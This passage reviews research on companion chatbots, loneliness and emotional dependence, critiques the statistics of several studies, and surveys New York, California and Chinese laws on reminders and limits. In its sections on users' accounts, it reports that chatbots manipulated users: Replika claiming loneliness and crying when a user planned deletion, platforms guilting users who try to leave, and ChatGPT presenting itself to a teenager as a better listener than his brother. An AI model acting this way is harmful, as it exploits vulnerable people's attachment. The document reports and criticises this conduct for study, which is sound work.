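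Wellbeing is the average of six answers, each given on a scale from 1 to 7. The answers cover satisfaction with life, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support from other people and a sense of belonging.

At equal intensity of use, people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing than other users (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). But users scored 0.27 points higher for each standard deviation of intensity. The researchers call these coefficients standardized, but their baseline of 4.57 shows that wellbeing is still in points on the seven-point scale.

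To see how disclosure comes in, write *C* = 1 for someone who uses chatbots mainly for companionship and *C* = 0 for anyone else. *D* is how far the person's disclosure score lies above or below the average, in standard deviations. Leaving out age, gender and other background variables, the model is:

*wellbeing* = *baseline* − 0.28*C* + 0.08*D* − 0.38(*C* × *D*)

For most users, *C* is 0 and the coefficient is 0.08, so those who were more comfortable confiding were very slightly happier. For companionship users, it is 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30, so those who were more comfortable confiding were unhappier. A companionship user one standard deviation above the average for disclosure scores 0.58 points lower than a non-companionship user with average disclosure. A companionship user one standard deviation below the average scores 0.02 points higher than that same user, which is practically no difference.

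The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), reports lower wellbeing among participants who were more willing to share sensitive information, as though this held for everyone, when it held for only about 133 people. When the researchers used people's own descriptions to identify companionship users, the group was much larger, and the −0.38 shrank to −0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

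Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. The coefficient for intensity was 0.30 for non-companionship users and, after an adjustment of −0.31, −0.01 for companionship users. Heavy companionship users therefore had about the same wellbeing as light ones. The gap between the two groups widened with intensity because heavy non-companionship users had higher wellbeing than light ones.

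The chat records suggest why unhappy people might confide more. Of the conversations with a high level of self-disclosure, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress and 18.0 percent involved suicidal thoughts. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts would report low wellbeing however the chatbot replied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unhappier people may seek companionship and disclose more, and a single survey can't rule this out.

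### Users with few confidants

The researchers measured offline networks with two questions adapted from the Lubben scale, which asked how many relatives and how many friends people could talk to about private matters. People reported about two of each on average. Those with networks one standard deviation smaller were 3 percentage points more likely to choose companionship as their main reason, and their disclosure scores were 0.10 standard deviations higher. Intensity did not differ with network size.

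Isolated people are slightly more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. Network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explain about 3 percent of the variation in who gives that reason. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* found a similarly weak link with loneliness. Lonelier people found chatbots a little easier to talk to, with a correlation of 0.11, but didn't use them more often.

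Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship goes with worse outcomes among isolated users than among others, which is the comparison that matters more for this report's question. The coefficient for the difference was 0.07, and the data fitted a model without it six to seven times better. However, the confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.28, and the average link between companionship and wellbeing in this model is −0.22, so they could have missed a difference as large as the link itself.

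More intensive use went with higher wellbeing and, unexpectedly, most strongly among people with smaller networks. Each standard deviation of intensity went with wellbeing 0.25 points higher among people with an average network, 0.36 points higher among those whose network was one standard deviation smaller, and 0.14 points higher among those whose network was one standard deviation larger. Stanford HAI reports the reverse, that intensive use by people with small networks went with poor wellbeing.

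Zhang and colleagues also describe the same coefficient in terms of how network size relates to wellbeing. A larger network went with wellbeing 0.51 points higher at average intensity of chatbot use, but only 0.40 higher among people who used chatbots more intensively. They suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends. But the statistics would be identical if chatbots helped people with few friends more, or if contented isolated people were more inclined to take up an absorbing hobby.

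A survey of older adults in Guangzhou makes the first of these alternatives look more plausible. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, and that the difference was larger among people with less human contact. But among the companionship users, those who were more emotionally dependent on the AI were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it. This supports treating frequent use and dependence separately. It doesn't show that dependence made anyone lonely, since lonely people may become dependent more easily. The participants were also not a random sample of older people, and they may have little in common with the Character.AI users, most of whom were 35 or younger.

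### Which came first

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by surveying the same people repeatedly. The usual method is a cross-lagged model, which in its simplest form is one equation:

*loneliness in May* = *a* × *loneliness in January* + *b* × *chatbot use in January*

Here *a* measures how much loneliness persists, and *b* measures how much chatbot use adds to the prediction. Suppose *b* is 0.1 (an invented value) and everything is measured in standard deviations. If two people were equally lonely in January but one used chatbots one standard deviation more, that person should be 0.1 standard deviations lonelier in May. Swapping loneliness and chatbot use in the equation tests whether lonely people later use chatbots more.

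Folk and Dunn tested both directions in their four surveys. According to Hedrih, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more in this way felt more isolated four months later. These results suggest that isolation and chatbot use may reinforce each other, but the link from chatbot use to isolation depends on a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected again went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

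In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says she thinks feelings of isolation shift fairly easily, while a person's general sense of being connected is part of a stable self-image that a chatbot is unlikely to change within months. Her explanation is reasonable, but measurement error could produce the same pattern.

A single question is a noisy measure. Two people might give the same answer in January, one because she has had a bad week and the other because he always feels that way. He is more likely to turn to a chatbot and also more likely to feel isolated in May. The equation treats them as equally lonely at the start, so it attributes the difference in May to the chatbot. A broader measure usually contains less noise, and when one was used, the apparent harm was no longer significant. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger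 than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first result appeared with both measures.

Even with perfect measurement, something else could raise both chatbot use in January and loneliness in May. Folk and Dunn checked for some obvious candidates, such as moving house, becoming a parent and breaking up with a partner. Hedrih reports that people felt less connected after a breakup but didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the results. A slowly failing marriage could still explain them, and it wouldn't appear on a list of events. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Dunn also says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

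*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports more mixed results from a panel survey. Students who felt more supported by chatbots were more anxious about social interaction at the next survey (a coefficient of 0.16), and anxious students were lonelier at the one after that (0.23). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect effect of about 0.04 towards more loneliness. But perceived support also directly predicted less loneliness. A student one standard deviation higher in perceived support was predicted to be 0.9 points less lonely at the next survey, on a scale from 8 to 32. Both effects could be real if chatbots comfort shy students but give them less reason to practise talking to people. Alternatively, shy students may look for support that doesn't involve people.

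### Character.AI users a year later

If the supposed chain holds, people who confide in a chatbot should be more likely to come back to it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, tested something close to this by surveying Character.AI users again after about a year. Those who had been more comfortable confiding at the start did not use chatbots more intensively a year later (coefficient −0.03, confidence interval −0.12 to 0.07), nor were they more likely to still be using them.

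The opposite link was clearer. People who had used chatbots intensively were more comfortable confiding in them a year later (0.28). Over this period, habit seems to lead to disclosure more than the reverse. Confiding in a chatbot could still bring someone back the next day, but two surveys twelve months apart would miss that effect.

The paper's subtitle states that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less human interaction, which is more than the data can support. Early use had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, once the researchers allowed for initial wellbeing and current use. The coefficients were −0.03 or −0.04 for all three aspects of use (intensity, companionship and disclosure). The claim rests on an indirect path: early users tended to remain users, and current users tended to be unhappier. The second link compares use and wellbeing in the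 same survey, so someone who became unhappy and then turned to the chatbot would count as evidence for it.

The evidence on human contact has the same weakness. At the follow-up, more intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others were happier (about 0.14):

*a* × *b* = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The effect is small, and the researchers asked about time spent with other people only at the follow-up, so they can't tell whether heavy users had given up company or had never had much. The findings are also inconsistent, since intensity went with higher wellbeing in the first survey and slightly lower wellbeing in this one. The two analyses adjust for different things, which may explain the reversal, but it still shows how much these small associations depend on the statistical model.

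Only 439 of the original 1,182 people returned, mostly because many had left the recruitment site. Unhappier people were more likely to return and intensive users less likely. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the intensive users who dropped out. Of those who returned, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, which suggests that many users can give them up.

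### Replika users before and after

Researchers can use Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums, to observe people before they became users of companion chatbots. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the largest Replika forum. They collected each person's posts from the year before and the year after their first appearance in any Replika forum. They did the same for people in forums about ChatGPT and similar chatbots, and for those in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa. A third comparison group came from forums about films and cute animals.

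Replika users might have been lonelier than these people from the start, so the researchers matched users across the groups. A statistical model estimated the probability that each person belonged to the Replika group, based on how often they had posted earlier, their use of the 500 most common words and how many of their earlier posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then compared Replika users with people from the other groups whose probability fell in the same band, such as 0.30 to 0.31. They dropped any band with too few Replika users or too few people from the other groups, which left 1,984 Replika users.

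The next step was to compare changes instead of levels:

*effect* = (*after* − *before*, Replika users) − (*after* − *before*, comparison group)

The estimated effect is the change among Replika users minus the change in a comparison group. If lonely posts rose from 2.0 to 3.0 percent among Replika users and from 2.0 to 2.4 percent in the comparison group (invented numbers), the estimate would be 0.6 percentage points. The real estimates for loneliness were 0.58 points against users of other chatbots, 0.58 against voice assistant users and 0.44 against the film and animal forums. An increase of 0.58 points is about one extra lonely post in every 170. For language about suicide, the estimates against the same three groups were 1.39, 0.95 and 0.61 points, respectively.

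Matching accounts well for differences visible in the earlier posts. Comparing changes also removes hidden differences that stay constant, such as a long-standing illness that made someone's posts equally gloomy in both years. Neither step accounts for something that happens just when a person takes up Replika. If a man's wife dies in March and he joins a Replika forum in April, his posts from the previous year look like those of a contented husband, so he is matched with someone similarly contented. His grief is then counted as an effect of Replika. This is probably common, since bereavement and breakups are among the reasons people give for trying a companion.

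The measure may also have changed. The researchers collected people's entire Reddit timelines, which after the starting date include posts in Replika forums, where people discuss company and feelings. In one post that the paper paraphrases, a user describes losing friends and feeling lonely, and asks whether Replika might help. A classifier would probably count that as a lonely post, although it describes the user's reason for trying Replika. Even "I was so lonely before I met my Replika" might count. ChatGPT forums aren't a fair comparison here, because people there mostly discuss software.

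The starting date is uncertain too, since people may use Replika for months before they post about it. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* overstates the evidence by calling the work one of the first causal studies of its kind. The increase in lonely language appeared against all three comparison groups, so it is unlikely to be chance, but a crisis at the time of adoption or a change of forum could explain it. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, is more cautious in the same article, saying that we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us.

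### Which design rules out what

Researchers have to make the groups alike at the start to rule out the first two rival explanations, that distress or loneliness came first. To show the third, that chatbots displace human contact, they have to measure that contact more than once.

| Design | Distressed people disclose more | Lonely people choose companions | Use displaces human contact |
|---|---|---|---|
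| Single survey | Can't be ruled out | Can't be ruled out | Can't show which came first |
| Repeated surveys | Less of a problem if the first survey measures distress well | Can be tested directly | Can be tested if every survey measures contact |
| Matched posts before and after | Ruled out only for distress that was visible earlier or stays constant | Ruled out only for loneliness that was visible earlier or stays constant | Hard to test, because posts reveal little about time spent with people |
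| Random assignment to use or not | Ruled out, apart from chance and dropout | Ruled out, apart from chance and dropout | Can be tested by comparing contact between the groups |

Random assignment solves the problem only for the variables that researchers assign, and Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people talked in their trial.

The best evidence for displacement therefore comes from the French trial and the two-week trial without AI. Both randomized AI use and found less human contact in the groups that used it. The Character.AI follow-up fits those results and extends them to people who chose a companion. But most people in the two trials weren't attached to a chatbot, and many had friends to see, so the evidence for displacement is weakest for the most isolated users.

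## Users' accounts and programmes for isolated people

Surveys and chat records show who uses companion chatbots and how much, but seldom why a particular person came back. Users can say what they were looking for and what happened beforehand. However, they may misremember, and people with a dramatic story are more likely to tell it, so it matters how researchers recruited participants.

### What came first

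Besides analysing Reddit posts, Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 American adults for an hour each in 2025. They advertised in Reddit and Facebook groups about companion chatbots and chose people of varied age and background from 573 responses. All 18 were still using a companion chatbot. They averaged about 6.7 on the short UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9. At least 16 had jobs and six had a spouse or partner, so the group was lonely but not obviously isolated.

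The researchers sorted the stories into three stages, adapted from Knapp's model of how human relationships grow and end. In the first, people tried a chatbot out of curiosity or because a friend had one, often during a lonely period. In the second, they gave it a name or a personality and relied on it more. One man chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who reminded him of his late girlfriend, and told the character everything. In the third, the chatbot was part of daily life and the thought of losing it upset them. Anything like emotional dependence first appears at this stage.

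Participants said they often confided in the chatbot while they were still trying it out, because so little was at stake. This order fits the supposed chain better than the follow-up of Character.AI users did, in which people who were more comfortable confiding did not use chatbots more a year later. But Yuan's team interviewed only people who had kept using the chatbot, which left out anyone who confided in Replika early and soon deleted it because the replies seemed robotic. The team also interviewed each person only once and used Knapp's stages to organize the answers. The interviews can therefore only illustrate the order, not test it.

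In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed posts about mental health from a Replika forum on Reddit. Lonely users generally wrote that they had sought out Replika because they were already lonely, not that it had made them lonely. This agrees with the surveys, which gave stronger evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots harm them.

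Other users weren't looking for a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support often begins by accident, for example when someone asks ChatGPT for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague. They revisit the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang's team, in which the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3 percent among participants assigned personal topics and by 5.4 percent among those who could talk about anything. People's preferences may therefore shift even if nobody tells them to confide in a chatbot.

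### Relying on a chatbot that doesn't quite understand

When users explain the appeal, they mention availability and the absence of judgment at least as readily as being understood. One of Yuan's interviewees valued a friend who was there "24/7", and another liked instant replies that never judged him. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar attractions in Reddit discussions, where users valued constant availability, anonymity and not having to burden anyone. Several posts in the Replika study also described the chatbot as better than people because it listens.

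The clearest account of withdrawal in Yuan's interviews came from a woman aged 18 to 24. She said Replika didn't understand her as fully as a real person would, and some of its replies sounded robotic. But she also said she no longer saw the need for friends, because Replika was enough. She had tried to put people first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with it. According to the table of participants, she had a job and a spouse or partner.

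This case shows that a user can come to rely on a chatbot even when they have human contact and don't feel fully understood, though one case can't show how often this happens. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told HIIT that companions subtly make human relationships seem more demanding, until people stop reaching out. The woman's account fits that description, but another interviewee describes the opposite. His conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, so he rehearsed with a fictional character who resembled her, which helped him work out what to say.

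A listening cue can fail an isolated person in particular. A third interviewee's chatbot advised him to look for more people to talk to, but he had no one. The advice would have suited most users, but a friend who knew him would not have given it.

### A chatbot that seems to need its user

Laestadius and colleagues define emotional dependence as an excessive attachment that continues even though it harms the user. Needing the chatbot and being distressed without it therefore don't meet the definition unless the attachment also causes harm. To find cases, they searched the forum for words such as "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal" and kept 582 relevant posts, written under 500 usernames between 2017 and 2021. Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. These counts are weak evidence about Replika users in general, since most of the search terms were words for distress.

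The most distinctive finding is that users felt responsible for the chatbot. Replika told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty about neglecting it and imagined it waiting by the phone. Another believed their own low moods had "raised" a depressed Replika, and felt unable to delete it because they considered it a best friend. When a third said they planned to delete the app, Replika "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

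In these exchanges the user has become the listener and believes the chatbot needs to be understood, whereas ELIZA's users believed the program understood them. This is still an ELIZA effect, but it leads to dependence differently, because a person may return out of duty even when the conversation brings no comfort. A chatbot can't be hurt by neglect in the way these users feared, so their sense of duty helped nobody except perhaps the company.

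Not all of these users believed that the chatbot had feelings. One wrote that "she's not real" but also that they really loved each other. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT as companions, also describes users who formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. A teenager quoted in a later study knew that the chatbot wasn't real but felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it.

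Replika's claims to be lonely were partly a result of its design. Smith and colleagues point out that some companion chatbots act as though they depend on the user's daily visit, and that some reward frequent use with new abilities. They also cite a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly showed more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. The participants came from social media groups devoted to companion chatbots, where attached users are easiest to find.

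### Reliance in adults' conversations

In forum posts, users choose what to tell other people, often at a bad moment. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead studied conversations that adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika. An earlier team had surveyed 303 users, and 167 agreed to share their chats. After removing screenshots and pure storytelling, Nguyen's team had 114 transcripts from 110 people. Three to five annotators read each transcript, looking for 14 behaviours that previous research had linked to emotional overreliance, meaning reliance that becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's own judgment.

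At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of the transcripts. Some of the behaviours are very mild, so this figure does not measure how many users relied too much on their chatbot. For example, one person was counted for asking a character about its life as a spy. The table shows the share of all 114 transcripts that contained each of nine of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Transcripts | Share |
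|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing details of one's private life | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting its personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Depending on it for comfort | 16 | 14% |
| Letting it judge one's feelings or relationships | 13 | 11% |
| Calling it uniquely able to meet one's needs | 5 | 4% |
| Saying one no longer needs to talk to others | 5 | 4% |
| Expressing distress about the attachment | 2 | 2% |
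| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1% |

The behaviour in the first row, treating the AI as a companion, is the closest to the ELIZA effect. At least 42 of the 58 people in that row showed no dependence on the AI for comfort in their transcripts, even if everyone who did show it was also in that row. This behaviour alone is therefore a poor sign of dependence. But many of the conversations were too short for much to develop. Where dates were available, half of the participants' chat histories covered about two and a half hours or less.

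The annotators found harm in 12 transcripts, or 10.5 percent. They counted only harm connected to the chatbot, so grief about a divorce did not qualify unless the conversation had made it worse. However, they coded "dependency" as both a behaviour and a harm. Nguyen and colleagues report that emotional dependence often occurred together with harm, but in nearly half of those pairings the harm was dependency.

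One of the 12 users had just discovered that his wife of 20 years was cheating on him. When he told Replika, it asked for his name. In the researchers' paraphrase, he replied that it wasn't listening and demanded that it pretend to be human for once. He plainly knew he was talking to a program, but was hurt when it stopped behaving like a listener. Another user said that confiding in an AI made her sad because it felt as if she had no one else.

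### Teenagers' posts

For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They searched for words that suggested attachment, distress or overuse, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by teenagers aged 13 to 17. The final analysis covered 3,930 posts by 3,523 people. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of the model's teenage labels were correct, though nobody verified the posters' ages.

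The search favoured posts about problems, so the number of posts on each theme can't show how common those problems are among teenagers. Several teenagers wrote that they could get support at once, without asking a parent's permission or waiting for an appointment. One tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than doing so with a person. Another practised romantic conversations and then told a crush the truth. Others gave up sleep, schoolwork and friends, or kept choosing the chatbot over revision as exams approached.

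Some accounts describe true dependence. One teenager woke up to find the site down and had a panic attack. Another built a replacement for the platform because they couldn't bear to wait for it to return.

Namvarpour and colleagues think a chatbot feels like a partner because it answers what the user has just said, seems to share a past with the user, and has a recognizable personality. The first two are listening cues. In earlier research they cite, chatbots that remembered personal details seemed more familiar and users disclosed more to them, but inaccurate or insensitive recall damaged trust. Memory made little difference over four weeks in Kirk's trial, but the teenagers who kept reminding a character of its own history had probably invested much more in it than the trial's participants had in their chatbots.

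### When a companion changes or disappears

Users' reactions to losing a chatbot are more direct evidence of attachment than their predictions of how they would feel. In late 2020 Replika's makers began charging a subscription for features that had been free. Laestadius and colleagues found posts from people who couldn't afford it, including one who described crying themselves to sleep after losing the one friend who would not leave. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite.

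A 2026 study by De Freitas's team at Harvard measured such reactions on a larger scale. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the team compared 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums, written in the 30 days before and after two major updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika forum and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common, and users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

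Some of this was ordinary annoyance, because Replika's customers had lost something they paid for. The share of negative posts can also rise more than unhappiness does, because an unpopular update brings unhappy people to a forum while contented users stay away. But some users said the product had become someone else, which annoyed customers don't usually say. Among the posts about losing an attachment, about 20 percent in the Replika forum and 15 percent in the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". The researchers analysed the words in the posts and did not assess anyone clinically.

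The updates also help show what people had been attached to. Both chatbots remained just as available and could still paraphrase and ask follow-up questions, so these features can't fully explain the attachment. People seem to have missed romance in one case and warmth in the other, which fits Kirk's finding that a warm manner matters more than memory. Some teenagers missed even smaller things, such as a character's usual emojis. One thought a companion could be recreated on another service but wouldn't feel like the same one.

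Grief shows attachment but not necessarily harm, since people also grieve for friends who did them only good. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI isn't a problem in itself and can make people more resilient, but that it exposes them to the company's decisions. Friends may also move away or change, but a company can change thousands of companions overnight.

### Availability, alternatives and awkward goodbyes

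Laestadius told Scientific American that being able to have one's feelings validated 24 hours a day carries "an incredible risk of dependency". Constant availability may strengthen an attachment, but people can form one without it. Kirk's participants talked to their chatbot for only a few minutes each weekday and still became more attached to the warmer versions.

*Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction* describes the sociological theory of power and dependence, in which a person depends more on someone for a resource, such as company, when fewer others can provide it. According to this theory, an isolated user would depend more on the same chatbot than a sociable user would, even if both felt equally heard and neither thought it had a mind. In the Replika posts, one user who was about to self-harm needed the chatbot to help because there were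 no "real people" to talk to, and its replies made things worse.

The theory doesn't fit every finding. Character.AI users with smaller social networks did not use chatbots more intensively, although intensity is only a rough measure of dependence. It is also unclear what counts as an alternative. Sixteen of Yuan's 18 interviewees had used more than one companion, and in principle each could replace another, but a user attached to one particular character may not accept a substitute.

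Shi and colleagues cite evidence that companion platforms use manipulative tactics when users try to end a conversation. A teenager in Namvarpour's study described a character that seemed upset whenever the user mentioned leaving. Unlike a listening cue, which makes the conversation feel worthwhile, such a reply makes users feel unkind for leaving. It can prolong a conversation without deepening attachment, since people may stay out of politeness. Politeness may also explain why some of Kirk's participants said goodbye to their chatbot.

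Two cases involve more serious claims. Nguyen and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide. Shi and colleagues describe Senate testimony by the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had written that his brother knew only the side of him that he let his brother see, while it had seen everything and was "Still listening. Still your friend." This message presented the chatbot as a better listener than his brother. Neither case can show what would have happened without the chatbot, although chat records can show what it wrote.

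### Programmes for lonely adults

Some organizations offer chatbots specifically to lonely people. In *Bonding With Bot*, Dosovitsky and Bunge (2021) studied a version of Tess, a mental health chatbot that teaches coping skills by text message. Between August 2019 and February 2020, 7,099 adults in the United States and Canada signed up through Facebook advertisements that read "are you feeling lonely?"

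The chatbot Tess asked users how likely they were to recommend it to a friend, from 0 to 10, and the average answer was 8.67. Of the 898 comments that explained a score, 277 said that Tess had helped and 240 described a bond with it. One person wrote of having "a new friend". Users called Tess caring, non-judgmental and open to listening. Only 70 comments complained about technical issues.

These results are weaker than they look. Tess asked the question only of users who had talked to it enough, which excluded people who lost interest on the first day, so only 777 people, about 11 percent of those who signed up, answered. Tess itself asked for the rating, in the words "recommend me", which may have encouraged polite answers, though Heyselaar could not reproduce Nass's finding of such politeness. The company that developed Tess collected the data before passing it to the researchers, and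 the study had no control group.

Tess may not have reached the people it was meant for either. The programme was for adults and older adults, but only about 15 percent of those who gave their age were over 65. Sixty-three percent of those who described their household lived with someone else, though they may well have been lonely. More than half of those who reported an income had less than $15,000 a year. Dosovitsky and Bunge's results concern satisfaction with the chatbot and don't show whether anyone became less lonely or more dependent.

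A pilot programme in New York gave nearly 1,000 older adults an AI chatbot to talk to and reported a decline in loneliness. Osmonbekov mentions the programme in *Fortune* but gives no figure for the decline and doesn't mention a control group. Without one, the decline is hard to interpret, because people tend to join such a programme when they are at their loneliest, and many would feel somewhat better later anyway, as the students without the Flourish app did. Older people in a pilot may also enjoy the attention of its staff. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger thinks that a chatbot can't replace the richness of human relationships, but that what it offers is "not nothing". For a housebound person with no visitors, it may be more relevant to compare a chatbot with having no company than with human relationships.

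### Whether this amounts to dependence

Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of people whose companion chatbot had changed or disappeared, or who feared that it would. They conclude that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on companion chatbots as a clinical disorder. The reports of withdrawal, addiction and depression came largely from what users wrote or said, rather than from diagnoses made with standard instruments. The studies also found associations, so they can't show that losing a chatbot caused the distress, let alone that using it had created the vulnerability.

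The reviewers' search method probably makes the reactions look more uniform than they are. They looked for studies that mentioned dependency, attachment, grief or distress, and included only those with free access. Such studies are unlikely to feature people who were untroubled and switched to another app. Even so, the reviewers found that some users responded to a disruption by spending more time with other people, and for them losing the chatbot may have been a mild benefit.

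The sceptics are right to object to the word "addiction", which suggests a known illness with a known course. Nobody has shown either for companion chatbots. But a person can be emotionally dependent without being ill. Emotional dependence here means needing a chatbot and suffering without it, as did the teenager who panicked during an outage and the user who cried over a subscription. These accounts show that this happens to some people, but not how often.

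Users' accounts are less informative about isolation. Hardly any of these researchers counted their participants' friends and relatives, and none compared isolated users' reactions with those of equally heavy users who had plenty of company. De Freitas told Boles that he didn't know how much the reactions to the updates were due to the users, who might have fewer offline friends, and how much to the design of the apps, though he suspects both contributed.

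## Tests of reminders, limits and other countermeasures

Researchers can find out what people depend on in a chatbot by changing or removing part of it. If people depend on it because they mistakenly believe that someone is listening, a reminder that it's a machine should make them less dependent. If they come for comfort or out of habit, the reminder should have little effect, and a time limit or a less warm manner might have more. Several governments now require such changes or soon will.

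### What the laws require

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell all users that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this reminder at the start of each conversation, or just once a day if a user starts several that day, and at least every three hours if a conversation continues. The rule took effect in November 2025, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

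New York's definition of an AI companion, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, relies partly on listening cues. To meet the definition, a system must simulate a lasting, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because "and" joins the three conditions, a company could argue that a chatbot that never asks about feelings unprompted isn't a companion.

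California's current law, *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. An adult who uses an openly artificial companion may therefore see a notice every day in New York and none in California. When a company knows that a user is under 18, it must tell them that the chatbot is an AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Companies must also refer users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

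Few participants, if any, in the month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang's team would have talked long enough to see a reminder that appears after three hours.

Both states have passed stricter laws for users under 18. California's Adam's Law, named after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. By default, the law limits children to one hour per session and two hours a day with any one company's chatbots (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). It also switches off memory of earlier conversations, with some leeway for users aged 16 and 17. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be conscious, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The law also removes the current three-hour reminder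 for minors, apparently six months before the replacement begins.

On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors from 1 January, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on unsafe AI companion features for minors* (2026), the chatbot may presumably answer that failing must be disappointing, but it may not say that it feels sad for her. It also may not use two listening cues, asking unprompted how she is coping with her parents' divorce and bringing up the exam the next day.

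None of these laws singles out isolated people, so a widower who talks to Replika all evening gets the same protection as any other adult.

China's rules, in force since 15 July 2026, aim to curb emotional dependency on AI companions, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). Platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. A draft of the rules, summarized in CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, required a reminder at first use, at each new login, after two hours of continuous use and whenever the provider detected signs of excessive reliance.

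Reminders triggered by signs of reliance target dependent users better than reminders on a timer, but only if the system detects those signs accurately. Suppose 1 percent of users are dependent, and a detector catches 80 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else (invented figures). Among 10,000 users, it would flag 80 dependent people and 495 others, so most reminders would go to people who didn't need them.

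### The argument about reminders

New York lawmaker Alex Bores defends reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He accepts that people know they are talking to an AI, but thinks they start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts them as they become attached.

Linnea Laestadius, who studied the Replika forum, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that compulsory reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. They also warn that reminders could make already isolated people more distressed. They think the wording and timing need care, but don't reject every reminder. UW-Milwaukee describes the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

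Both sides therefore agree that most users know the chatbot is not human. This doesn't defeat Bores's argument, because someone can know a fact without having it in mind. But the required message corrects only the belief that the partner is human, which hardly any of these users hold. They are more likely to believe, mistakenly, that the chatbot cares about them, and they could read "you are not communicating with a human" every morning and still believe it. A message saying that the program won't notice if they never come back would address that mistake, but it would be cruel to show it to someone who has nobody else.

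The risk to isolated users is plausible too. A reminder might sadden someone who feels that she has only an AI to confide in, as one user in the study by Nguyen and colleagues did. It might prompt others to phone a friend, but only if they have a friend to phone. Users who confide in a chatbot because no person is listening could even find the reminder reassuring and disclose more.

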